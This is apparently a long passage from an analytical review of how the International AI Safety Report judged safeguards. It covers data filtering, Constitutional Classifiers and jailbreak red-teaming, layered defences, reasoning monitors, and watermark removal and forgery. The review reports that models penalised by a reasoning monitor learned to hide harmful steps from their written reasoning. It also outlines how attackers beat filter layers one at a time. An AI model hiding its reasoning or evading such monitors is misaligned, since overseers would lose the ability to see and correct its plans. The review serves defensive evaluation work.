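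The 2026 report also mentions OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, as an example of developers adopting some of these techniques. OpenAI reported that adversarially fine-tuned versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability. OpenAI ran this test itself, and the result alone doesn't show whether the safeguards worked or the models weren't capable enough to reach the thresholds.

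Research published since February 2026 mostly supports filtering:

- *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extends the test to models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse mainly at tasks involving viral proteins, and larger models were generally affected more. This matters because developers usually release specialised biology models with open weights.
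- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make a model worse at predicting unwanted text. They alternated it with normal pre-training, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. At 1 billion weights, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model as after filtering alone.
- *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviews the field and gives a reason to expect such results, since models acquire most of their core knowledge during pre-training. It also lists unanswered questions about filtering.

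The DETER result supports acting during pre-training, but it also shows that an attacker with enough resources can overcome filtering alone. A model trained on filtered text caught up with the unfiltered one, and suppression only increased the resources needed to catch up. The experiment used a much smaller model than the ones people worry about, although the trade-off between resistance and lost performance improved with model size.

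There is now enough evidence to say that filtering training data withstands tampering better than unlearning or refusal training, at least for scientific knowledge in small models, but too little to support a general figure such as a tenfold advantage. A stronger test would involve training a model close in size to the leading open-weight ones and letting independent attackers choose their own data and methods. Training several such models from scratch, with and without the filter, would be expensive, so the companies that already pay for pre-training are best placed to do it. Some of them say they filter their data, but when *Deep Ignorance* appeared, none had published precise details of what they removed or how they judged the result.

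## Filters, monitors and layered safeguards

A company that runs a model on its own servers can also add filters, monitors and human checks, which users of open-weight models can leave out. Later editions of the report rate these safeguards more favourably for closed models. The interim report described content filters as generally imperfect, while the 2026 summary table calls them "very effective", the strongest praise it gives any of its 17 techniques. Layered safeguards are harder to judge because their value depends on whether the layers fail on the same attacks.

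### The path of one request

Suppose a man asks an AI agent how to purify a restricted chemical and tells it to order the equipment. He says it is research for a novel. On a well-defended service, the request would go through several checks:

1. An input filter, a classifier separate from the model, gives the message a score. Above a set threshold, the service refuses before the model runs. Here the talk of a novel lowers the score enough for the message to pass.
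2. The model may refuse because of its training. Suppose it doesn't.
3. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A reasoning monitor, usually another language model, checks that text for signs of a harmful plan.
4. An internal monitor checks the model's internal states for patterns that tend to accompany harmful answers.
5. An output filter scores the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off mid-sentence.
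6. Before the agent orders anything, it shows its plan and waits for the user to confirm.
7. The service logs the exchange, so that staff can look for patterns across conversations and close the account.

Asking the user to confirm a plan doesn't help when the user is the attacker. It is useful against prompt injection, as in the earlier example of the forwarded invoices, where the user would see a plan he never asked for. The output filter has the opposite weakness, because it can catch a recipe for a poison but not a forwarded invoice.

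As with refusal training, setting a filter's threshold to stop more attacks also blocks more innocent questions, which are far more common than attacks. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of which are real attempts to get weapons information, and its filter catches 95 of those. If the filter adds 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, it blocks 3,800 requests, and at least 3,705 of them are innocent. If it adds 0.05 points, it blocks 500, and at least 405 are innocent. The 0.38 and 0.05 figures come from tests of real filters.

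### A measured filter

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic published the most detailed early test of filters around a commercial model in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The filters protect Anthropic's own models.

The method starts with a "constitution", a list of rules about what is and isn't allowed. The rules allow explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not scaling up production of a restricted chemical. A language model without refusal training writes thousands of allowed and forbidden requests and answers. Programs then translate and paraphrase them and combine them with known jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks. The researchers fine-tune two classifiers, one for inputs and one for outputs, on this material and on ordinary harmless text. To cover a new danger, they can change the rules and generate new data.

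Users see an answer as it is generated, so the output classifier has to assess it before it is complete. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful, and the service stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimated that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None got all ten answers in even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and none got more than six in detail similar to that model's. One submission looked like a complete success, but only because a fault in the surrounding software sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had raised an alarm.

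The prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. For the later version, the researchers used smaller classifiers and a set of automated attacks that they had kept out of training:

| | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks refused | 14% | Over 95% |
| Change in refusals of real user traffic | – | +0.38 percentage points |
| Extra computing power to run the model | – | 23.7% |

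The filters cut the share of attacks that were not refused from 86% to under 5%. But people spent months attacking an earlier version, while the low overhead was measured on a later one. The paper's opening claim that robustness and practicality are compatible therefore depends on the later version resisting people as well as it resisted stored attacks. Earlier defences that did well against stored attacks often did worse against people.

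### The 2026 successor

Anthropic's next paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), found that two kinds of attack worked against the earlier design because each classifier received only half of the exchange. A request can be hard to interpret without the answer, and an answer can look harmless without the request. These attacks also weakened the protected model, with two of them cutting its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. A filter can therefore reduce the danger even when an attacker gets past it, though the gap between the two figures suggests that attackers could find methods with a smaller loss of accuracy.

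The researchers replaced the input classifier with one that checks the answer together with the request. This worked better but cost 50% more than the old pair, so they added a cheap first check called a linear probe:

P(harmful) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the model's internal state for the current token, *w* and *b* are values learned in training, and σ is the function used earlier to turn a reward gap into a probability. Since the model has already computed *h*, the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, the paper estimates that the probe needs 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores.

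Attackers tried to get each version of the system to answer eight forbidden questions. In the paper, a finding counts as "high-risk" if a single attack gets detailed answers to more than five of them.

| System | High-risk findings | Attempts | Findings per million attempts | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
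| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The large fall in cost is easy to believe. If the earlier design still added roughly a quarter to the cost of running the model, the final one adds less than 1%. The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker. If the two were equally easy to break, a gap at least this large would appear about 15% of the time. There is stronger evidence for checking the whole exchange. The three systems that do so had 8 findings in 993,000 attempts, a difference from the earlier design that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. Both estimates treat the findings as independent and ignore that the systems protected different Claude models and that the questions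 and prizes changed between rounds.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. However, experts outside the prize programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers, and the programme alone would have missed these jailbreaks.

### How the verdict on filters rose

| Edition | Benefit | Limit |
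|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | "can significantly reduce risks from some failures" | Can be vulnerable to attacks |
| 2025 report, January 2025 | Often easy, simple and effective in typical uses | Moderately skilled users can often get round them |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | Can prevent many potential harms | "substantial limitations" |
| 2026 report, February 2026 | "very effective" against accidents and misuse | Extra computing; "vulnerable to some attacks" |

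The middle two rows cover monitoring and intervention in general, including filters, because those editions give no separate verdict on filters.

The assessment of filters first became less favourable. The interim report had used the phrase about moderately skilled users only for tools that detect or mark AI-generated content. In January 2025 Bengio applied it to monitoring as a whole, and added that scientists had no thorough measurements of how well these methods work in real use or how easily people get round them. By 2026 the assessment had become more favourable, with the stated limit weakened to "some attacks" and the stated benefit strengthened to "very effective".

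The Constitutional Classifiers study could have justified much of this. It appeared in the same month as the 2025 report, too late for that edition, and the Second Key Update cites it. But the only source cited for "very effective" in the 2026 table is apparently a different one, because it lacks the asterisk that marks company research, which the Constitutional Classifiers paper has in the Second Key Update's reference list. That paper's successor came out after the 2026 report's evidence cut-off.

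The table is again more favourable than the text around it, because only the table includes misuse among the things filters prevent very effectively. The text says that filters and monitors prevent many kinds of unintentional harm but are imperfect, "especially under malicious attacks optimised to make them fail". The Anthropic results support the table's wider claim in one narrow case, weapons information, where a developer can write clear rules and spend heavily on testing. Nobody has shown comparable results for fraud or harassment, where the same sentence can be innocent or harmful depending on who sends it.

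### Monitors inside the model and in its reasoning

The report gives internal monitors less support. According to the 2026 table, they are an efficient way to detect deception, but current methods lack robustness and reliability. The good results for Anthropic's probe are consistent with this because that probe looks for dangerous chemistry and biology. Researchers can collect thousands of examples of dangerous answers but have few confirmed examples of a model deceiving someone.

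Reasoning monitors are attractive because a person can read the evidence. The interim report warned that asking a model to explain its decisions "tends to produce misleading answers". The 2025 report weakened this to "can also lead to misleading answers". Neither warning was about the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which became common only with later models. The First Key Update discussed that kind of reasoning and cited three studies in which the written steps did not always match how the model had reached its answer.

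The Second Key Update identified a further problem that arises when developers use the monitor in training. If they penalise a model whenever the monitor flags its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty either by dropping the harmful plan or by leaving it out of the text, and training favours both equally. Bengio cited research in which models concealed suspicious steps and still produced the undesired output. Developers who correct a model's reasoning in this way therefore can no longer trust it.

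The 2026 table keeps both warnings but describes reasoning monitors as "an effective way to understand and spot flaws in how models reason". This states the benefit more firmly than before, but the editions give no figure for how many harmful plans such a monitor misses.

### Human confirmation

All the full-length editions call human oversight essential in some high-stakes uses but impractical in many other applications, such as chat services with millions of users. The 2025 report added a discussion of automation bias, people's tendency to trust automated systems too much. The Second Key Update reported that some developers now require users to confirm an agent's plan before it acts.

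Automation bias affects whether users catch dangerous plans, as well as how quickly they decide. A user who confirms forty harmless plans in a morning will probably confirm the next one without reading it, especially if he assumes that the company's filters would have caught anything dangerous. His check then fails mostly when the filters have failed, which is the only time it is needed.

### What another layer is worth

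The interim report's passage on building safeguards into AI systems had one sentence on layering, which said that several layers increase "the level of assurance". A short paragraph elsewhere, on safety engineering, introduced the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and a stack of slices stops most things if the holes don't line up. It recommended "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence". The later editions' sections on safeguards omit the important word "independent".

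In January 2025 Bengio named the strategy "defence in depth" and stated that multiple layers "create stronger protection" but add cost, delay and privacy concerns. Ten months later the strategy was the first highlight of the Second Key Update, which said that layering flawed techniques can offer "much stronger protection". The 2026 report says that defence-in-depth "may be needed to prevent certain harmful outcomes". This more cautious wording is about whether a single safeguard is enough, whereas the earlier editions described how much layers help. The 2026 report doesn't withdraw that earlier claim, since the same section reports progress on systems with "multiple effective layers".

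None of these passages quantifies the benefit of layering. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says the same of the wider field, where "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". It gives the basic rule that, if layers fail independently, the share of attacks that get through is the product of the shares that each layer misses.

If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, then of 1,000 attacks, 100 pass the first layer, 10 pass the second and 1 (0.1%) passes the third. If all three layers miss the same 100 attacks, those 100 (10%) get through, and the second and third layers add no protection. Testing each layer separately would not distinguish these cases, because each layer misses 10% of attacks in both.

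Real systems probably fall between these extremes. Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks overall, but 5% of attacks are unusually good and each layer misses 90% of those. Each layer must then miss about 5.8% of the rest. Suppose also that the layers fail independently within each group.

| Layers | Independent failures | 5% unusually good attacks | Identical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
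| 2 | 1% | 4.4% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.3% | 10% |

In the middle column, three layers let through 37 times as many attacks as the product rule predicts, and a fourth layer barely helps. Nearly every attack that gets past two layers is among the unusually good 5%. A layer that catches those attacks would help more, even if it did worse on ordinary ones.

### Whether safeguards fail together

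Older engineering evidence suggests that failures are rarely independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately to the same specification would fail on different inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. The paper also describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues of programs written by twelve AI models. Combining five of the programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

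Layered AI safeguards often share weaknesses. In Anthropic's system, a classifier fine-tuned from one Claude model protects another Claude model, so an odd phrasing that confuses one may well confuse the other. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that no single technique is safe enough, so extremely high safety requires several, as in a nuclear plant that has surveillance and emergency plans in addition to its normal controls. But extra layers add less safety when they have the same weaknesses.

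Cunningham and colleagues found that, on about 7,000 stored exchanges from human attackers, the probe's scores were less correlated with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers were with each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, with less computation. This is probably because the probe uses different information from a classifier that reads the text. The result suggests choosing layers that work in different ways over adding more of the same kind.

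It is difficult to measure whether strong safeguards fail together, because researchers need to see both fail and a good safeguard seldom does. A developer can therefore show that each of its safeguards works well long before it can show that they work well in combination. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) included a guard model that blocked 96% of attacks, which left too few failures to compare with those of other safeguards. The paper concludes that its method is informative where defences are weak but not where they are strong, and leaves the problem open.

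Even independent layers may give less protection than the product rule suggests, because the rule applies to attacks that arrive at random, and an attacker can work on one layer at a time. If each of three layers misses 10% of attempts, an attacker who has to beat all three at once needs about 1,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can tell which layer blocked an attempt, and can keep what worked against the others, needs about 30. The Second Key Update cites research in which attacks designed to break each layer defeated a system with several layers. The sources for that finding and for the attacks on Anthropic's filters are all affiliated with AI companies.

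The 2026 section on safeguards says only that filters and monitors are weaker against attacks designed to defeat them, and doesn't repeat the warning about layered systems. Yet one of the three sources it cites for the growing use of layered systems is the one its summary table cites for attacks on filters.

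## Watermarks and detection of AI-generated content

Filters cannot stop a fabricated video or essay once it has left the developer's service, so people need another way to learn where it came from. A watermark hides a pattern in the content, provenance metadata is a signed record attached to the file, and a detector looks for traces of generation in unmarked content. All four editions that judge safeguards describe these tools as useful but easy to evade. That judgment changed very little between May 2024 and February 2026, even though the citations behind it changed a good deal. The editions also treat the tools as sharing one weakness, although each has a different one.

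People often fail to recognise AI-generated content without detection tools. The 2026 report cites a study in which participants mistook GPT-4o's text for human writing 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation, and another in which people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases.

### A watermark made of word choices

At most points in a sentence, a language model has several acceptable next words. To watermark its output, the developer uses a secret key to pick out a random share γ of the vocabulary and makes the model somewhat more likely to choose words from that share. The result reads like ordinary prose. Anyone with the key can count the favoured words and check whether there are more of them than chance would produce:

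z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of words in the text and g is the number that fall in the favoured share. A writer who doesn't know the key would use about γT of them, and the square root is the standard deviation around that figure. So z is the number of standard deviations by which g exceeds what chance would produce. John Kirchenbauer, Jonas Geiping and colleagues introduced this test in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023).

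If a watermark favours a quarter of the vocabulary (γ = 0.25), an ordinary writer would use about 50 favoured words in a 200-word text, with a standard deviation of about six. A watermark that multiplies the odds of a favoured word by about 2.5 would raise the count to about 90, or 6.5 standard deviations above the expected number (z ≈ 6.5). With a detection threshold of z = 4, about one in 32,000 human-written texts would be wrongly flagged, so a score of 6.5 leaves almost no doubt that the text is watermarked. This calculation supports the January 2025 International AI Safety Report's statement that watermarks can identify AI content with nearly perfect accuracy if nobody has tampered with it.

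If someone replaces half the words, the 100 surviving words contain about 45 favoured ones and the 100 new words contain about 25. As a result, g falls to 70 and z to 3.3, below the threshold, so the test no longer flags the text even though half of it is still machine-written.

The position of the changes also matters. In the scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues described, the key and the preceding word together determine the favoured share of the vocabulary. Replacing one word therefore spoils the test for the next word too.

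| Which 100 of the 200 words the editor replaces | Expected favoured words | z |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 6.5 |
| One unbroken half | 70 | 3.3 |
| Words chosen at random | 60 | 1.6 |
| Every other word | 50 | 0 |

The same amount of editing can leave strong signs that a text is AI-generated or none at all, depending on where the edits fall. A paraphrasing program, which changes words throughout, removes more of these signs than a person who rewrites the introduction.

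Longer texts are easier to detect, because z grows with the square root of T. If one unbroken half of a text has been rewritten, about 35% of the words in the whole text are favoured, and the test needs around 300 words to reach the threshold. An untouched text with 45% favoured words needs only about 75. A rewritten news article may therefore still be detectable when a rewritten social media post is not. Some text can hardly carry a watermark at any length, because the model has too few words to choose from. A model reciting a famous poem has no choice of words, and a model writing computer code often has little.

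A watermark that made text worse would deter developers from using it. Sumanth Dathathri, Abigail See and colleagues at Google tested whether watermarking affects quality in *Scalable Watermarking for Identifying Large Language Model Outputs* (2024), using nearly 20 million live responses from the Gemini chatbot. Users rated watermarked and unwatermarked responses about equally. This is good evidence that a company can watermark text without annoying its customers, but the comparison did not test whether the watermark survives deliberate attempts to remove it.

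Images and audio have more room for a watermark than text does. A developer can change thousands of pixel values or sound samples by amounts too small to notice, and train a neural network to detect the pattern. Google's *SynthID-Image* (2025), by Sven Gowal and colleagues, describes one such system, which had marked over ten billion images and video frames.

### Signed metadata

Cameras already store the time, place and settings of a photograph in its file. An image generator can store its name in the same way, but anyone can edit such notes. A digital signature makes the edit visible. In the best-known standard, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the process runs roughly like this:

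1. The camera or program writes a record of how it made the file.
2. It computes a hash, a short number that changes if any part of the content changes.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a private key that only the manufacturer's devices or software hold.
4. A viewer's software recomputes the hash and uses a matching public key to check the signature.

Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes step 4, and a signed file fails it if someone alters the pixels, so a valid signature is strong evidence about a file. But deleting the whole record is easy. A screenshot contains none of it, and some websites discard metadata when a user uploads a picture, so a missing signature is evidence of almost nothing.

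The editions' confidence clearly rose only in their assessment of marks on genuine content. The interim report of May 2024 said it was unclear whether tampering could bypass encrypted watermarks in real photographs. Eight months later, Bengio judged that such methods would be very hard to tamper with at the device level, and cited evidence that encrypted signatures can prove authenticity and are very hard to counterfeit.

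That confidence is better justified for the signature than for the device that produces it. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its image authentication service after a user showed that its Z6III camera could sign a picture it had not taken. The user combined an unsigned image with a new shot in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, and the camera gave the result a valid signature without anyone breaking the encryption. Nikon then revoked the certificates it had issued.

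The 2026 summary table groups metadata with watermarks and lists both as open to forgery or removal by people who modify the content. This is true of ordinary metadata. For signed metadata, the table omits the 2025 edition's distinction between removal, which takes seconds, and forgery, which requires a stolen key or a fault like Nikon's.

### Detectors that need no mark

Detectors work without the cooperation of whoever made the content. Some are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI output. Others measure how predictable a text is, because language models tend to choose more likely words than people do.

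Predictability alone is an unreliable sign of machine writing, because a language model given an odd prompt produces odd text. *Spotting LLMs with Binoculars* (2024), by Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues, corrects for this with two similar language models. The method measures how surprising the text is to one model and divides that by how surprising the other model's predictions are to the first. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. The paper reported that the method caught over 90% of text by ChatGPT and other models while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human text.

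As with the filters in the previous section, the share of flags that are correct also depends on how common the real cases are. If 500 of 10,000 texts are AI-generated, a detector that catches 80% of them flags 400 correctly. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,500 human texts, that adds 95 false flags, so about one flag in five is wrong.

| Detector | Share of AI texts caught | Share of human texts flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are wrong |
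|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 80% | 1% | 400 | 95 | 19% |
| OpenAI's classifier of 2023 | 26% | 9% | 130 | 855 | 87% |
| Binoculars, at its reported rates | 90% | 0.01% | 450 | about 1 | 0.2% |

OpenAI published the rates in the second row when it released its classifier in January 2023, and withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy. If 5% of the texts checked were AI-generated, seven of every eight flags from that classifier would have been false. The share of AI text matters as much as the detector. If the share were 1%, more than half the flags from the detector in the first row would be wrong. If it were 50%, about one in eighty would be.

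A detector's false alarm rate can also be far higher for some groups than its average. The 2025 report mentions a study in which seven detectors often misclassified the work of non-native English writers. In that study, *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues ran 91 essays from an English test for foreign students through the detectors, which on average labelled 61% of them AI-generated. At least one detector flagged each of 89 essays. The detectors measured how predictable text is, and people writing in a second language write more predictably because they use a smaller vocabulary and more common phrases.

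Famous texts cause false alarms for a similar reason. They appear many times in the training data of all models, so they look highly predictable. The interim report and the 2025 report both give the example of a historical document. The 2025 report adds that detection performance varies between languages. It also says that fake-news detectors tend to flag truthful text as false if an AI wrote it, so readers should not treat signs of AI authorship as evidence that a text is false.

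### Whether better models make detection impossible

Vinu Sankar Sadasivan, Aounon Kumar and colleagues argued in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) that detection without a mark has a ceiling, which falls as models improve. The interim report cited their paper. They derived this bound:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two kinds of text are, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they never overlap. The best possible detector can reach an AUROC of 0.995 if TV is 0.9, 0.875 if TV is 0.5, and only about 0.6 if TV is 0.1. If a model imitated people perfectly, TV would be 0 and no detector could do better than guessing.

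The mathematics is sound, but the bound depends on how much text the detector sees, and small differences add up. Suppose single sentences have a TV of 0.1, which makes a detector nearly useless. If the sentences were independent, a standard inequality puts the TV for *n* of them at no less than 1 − 2e^(−0.005*n*). For 600 sentences that is 0.90, which makes a near-perfect detector possible again. Real sentences are not independent, so a detector would need more of them. Still, this suggests that an account's whole output will stay detectable for much longer than any one of its posts. Chatbots also have a recognisable style because developers train them to give answers that raters like (see the section on preference-based fine-tuning) rather than to imitate typical people.

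Recent results on text fit this more hopeful reading. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one. The commercial detectors did better, and the best, Pangram, had error rates close to zero in both directions, even on passages of 50 words or fewer and on text that had gone through "humanizer" programs meant to disguise it. In another 2025 study, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked people to judge whether 300 articles were AI-generated. A majority vote of five people who often used chatbots for writing was wrong about only one article. Text detectors are therefore no longer as unreliable as the 2023 studies made them look, at least in English and against the disguises of the time. However, a commercial detector that works today may not work on next year's models, and nobody outside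 the company can see how it reaches its score.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), by Nuria Alina Chandra and colleagues, tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online during 2024, including 45 hours of video. The best open-source detectors had scored well on older test sets, but on these fakes their AUROC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. A fall that large would take a nearly perfect detector down to about the level of guessing. The 2026 report describes a similar result, but it mistakenly says that the benchmarks, rather than the detectors, perform about 50% worse on real-world fakes.

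In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025), Viacheslav Pirogov and Maksim Artemev reported similar results on more than 500,000 fake images they generated with current methods. Fewer than half of the detectors they tested reached an AUROC above 0.6. Image compression alone made detection noticeably worse, which is a problem in practice because social media platforms routinely compress uploaded images.

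### Taking a mark off

Removing a watermark takes different skills in different media, but it usually involves making many small changes that interfere with detection and that people do not notice. Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that a determined attacker can always do this if they can tell whether a version is still good and can make small random changes that usually keep it good. The attacker changes the content a little, keeps the change if the quality holds, and repeats. After enough changes, the result is roughly a random pick from all the good versions, so it is unlikely to carry the watermark.

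The interim report cited this paper, so the first edition already included the strongest theoretical argument against watermarks. The paper's assumptions are reasonable for pictures, where any decent image model can make the changes. They are a little strange for text, because someone whose own model can judge and rewrite an essay to a high standard could usually have had that model write it and avoided the watermark.

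Later experiments show that image watermarks are easy to remove. In 2025, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner published an attack called UnMarker that works without access to the detector or knowledge of which watermark an image carries. It changes the image's frequency patterns, where any invisible watermark must leave some trace. The attack cut the best detection rate to 43% for the sturdiest watermarks they tested, which alter the structure of the picture. In a public contest at the end of 2024, entrants tried to remove invisible watermarks without spoiling the pictures. The winning team, Fahad Shamshad and colleagues, reported in 2025 that it had removed 95.7% of them.

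Audio is no better protected. In *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025), Yizhu Wen and colleagues tested nine audio watermarks against 22 kinds of distortion, including compression, playing the sound aloud and recording it again, and processing by AI tools. None withstood all 22, although their designers had claimed they were robust.

Tests of watermark robustness differ in how much effort they involve, and the editions do not distinguish between the levels. A person who uploads a clip to a website that compresses it is not attacking the watermark, someone who runs a downloaded removal tool is a casual attacker, and the contest winners were specialists. A watermark that survives compression is worth having even if specialists can remove it, because most people who share a fake did not make it and do not care whether it carries a mark.

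### Putting a false mark on

Removing a watermark lets a fake pass as possibly genuine, while adding a forged one makes a genuine photograph look fake. The 2025 report describes people profiting from general distrust by claiming that real evidence is AI-generated, which it calls the "liars' dividend". A politician caught on camera could use a forged watermark to support such a claim.

An attacker can work out roughly which words a text watermark makes more likely by sending the marked chatbot many prompts and counting which words follow which more often than in ordinary writing. The attacker can then forge the watermark by writing other text with those words. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev used this approach to forge or remove watermarks previously considered safe, for under $50 and with an average success rate above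 80%.

Some image watermarks can be forged from a single marked picture. Diffusion image generators start from random noise and refine it into a picture, and several watermarks are patterns in that starting noise. Andreas Müller and colleagues showed in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2025) that an attacker can run the process backwards on that picture, using a different model, and recover the noise well enough to put the mark on other images.

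A watermark that survives heavy editing will also survive malicious editing, and no better design will fully remove this trade-off. In the earlier example of a 200-word text with 90 favoured words, an attacker who changes ten scattered words, adding a "not" here and a slur there, spoils the test for about 20 words, so g falls to about 86 and z to 5.9. The test still attributes the text to the company's model with great confidence, though the model never wrote the slur. A signature would fail because any change breaks the hash. Signed metadata is therefore better for proving who made something, while a watermark is better for finding machine-made content after people have copied and compressed it.

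Watermarks and metadata work well together because they rarely fail on the same file by accident. A screenshot, for example, destroys the metadata but usually leaves the watermark. The 2026 report is optimistic about such combinations, citing a source from an AI company. As with the layered filters described earlier, this optimism depends on the two tools failing independently, but both fail when a generator applies neither.

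### Marks that nobody applies

In November 2025, Bengio's Second Key Update added a limit unrelated to attackers. Its highlights say that new tools exist but their implementation "remains inconsistent", and that their benefits depend on people using them properly and consistently. The two longer editions before it made this point less plainly, though both noted that marking genuine photographs would require changes to recording devices.

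In 2025, Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% of them and visible labels for deepfakes in 18%.

A rough calculation shows why the share of images that are marked matters more than the robustness of the marks. Suppose 38% of AI images carried a mark and 95% of the marks survived ordinary handling, so that a search for marks would find 36% of the images. An indestructible watermark would raise that to 38%, while doubling the share of marked images without improving robustness would raise it to 72%. The calculation treats a share of systems as a share of images, which probably understates how many images are marked, since large companies make more images and mark them more often. But someone making a fake for a harmful purpose can choose the generator, and has good reason to choose one that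 doesn't mark its images.

Watermarking is easy to turn off in open-weight models, because the marking usually happens in code that runs alongside the model, and a person who downloads both can delete the code. Researchers are trying to build watermarks into the weights, so that the model produces them no matter what software runs it, but the 2026 report lists making these watermarks survive later changes to the model as an open problem.

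Even if developers mark all AI-generated content, the marks don't help viewers when platforms discard or ignore them. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, including its provenance metadata, to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers in any way that the video was not real.

The Second Key Update also cites a more encouraging study, by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, of what companies had done about their voluntary promises to the White House. Companies had done the most about content provenance and the least about protecting model weights. The researchers scored what companies disclosed, so a company could do well by announcing a watermark even if some of its products didn't use it. Most image generators could still lack a usable mark even if provenance was the promise companies kept best, because the small companies behind many of those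 generators had promised nothing.

Instead of using watermarks, companies could log everything their models produce and compare suspect content with the log. The 2026 report notes that such logs become very large, that attackers can evade the comparison, and that companies would have to store what their users asked for. Watermarks raise a weaker version of this privacy concern. Bengio warned in 2025 that a mark identifying the user as well as the model could be used to track people. A mark that only identifies content as AI-generated avoids this problem but does not help the police find whoever made a fake.

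### The verdicts side by side

| Edition | Detectors without a mark | Benefit of watermarks | How watermarks fail | Who can defeat the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | "unreliable"; prone to false positives | Useful, like fingerprints | Can be removed | "moderately skilled users" |
| 2025 report, January 2025 | "Unreliable but still useful" | Nearly perfect if untouched; useful, like fingerprints | Removed by simple modifications; detectors tricked | From moderately skilled users to "sophisticated adversaries", depending on the chapter |
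| Second Key Update, November 2025 | Still developing; open to tampering | Can help trace content | Removed, forged or degraded by "relatively simple" processing | Not stated |
| 2026 report, February 2026 | "limited success rate" | Useful, like fingerprints | Often removed or altered; can be forged | "skilled actors" |

All three full-length editions compare watermarks to fingerprints, which police still find useful even though burglars can wear gloves. The comparison is fair for removal but poor for forgery, because few criminals can leave someone else's fingerprints, while an attacker with one marked image can copy its mark onto another. The report used the comparison before its conclusion on watermarks included forgery, and the 2026 edition kept it.

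The editions differ on how much skill an attacker needs to defeat a watermark, and the changes show no trend. The interim report referred to moderately skilled users. The 2025 edition contradicts itself. Its chapter on manipulating public opinion says that moderately sophisticated actors can usually get round watermarks, but it refers the reader to the chapter on fake content, which attributes removal to sophisticated adversaries. Its section on safeguards says that simple modifications are enough. The November update also mentioned simple processing but did not say who would do it, and the edition published three months later described the attackers as "skilled" again. No edition gives a measurement that would justify any of these changes.

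The report's claim about how often these safeguards can be circumvented did not change between January 2025 and 2026. The 2026 key points use the word "often", which looks stronger than the plain "can be removed" of 2024, but the 2025 edition had already used "often" in its judgment on monitoring tools, which covers content detection, and "usually" for watermarks.

In the Second Key Update, Bengio concluded that defences "currently lag behind adaptive attacks", the sharpest statement in the series. The evidence cited for it is thinner than the wording suggests. It consists of Google's paper on SynthID-Image, a survey of watermarks for generated images, and a proposal for a watermark that detects tampering. Two of the three introduce or describe defences. Such papers do review attacks, so they can support the claim indirectly. The conclusion was right, but the update cites none of the attack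 experiments above, which would have been stronger evidence.
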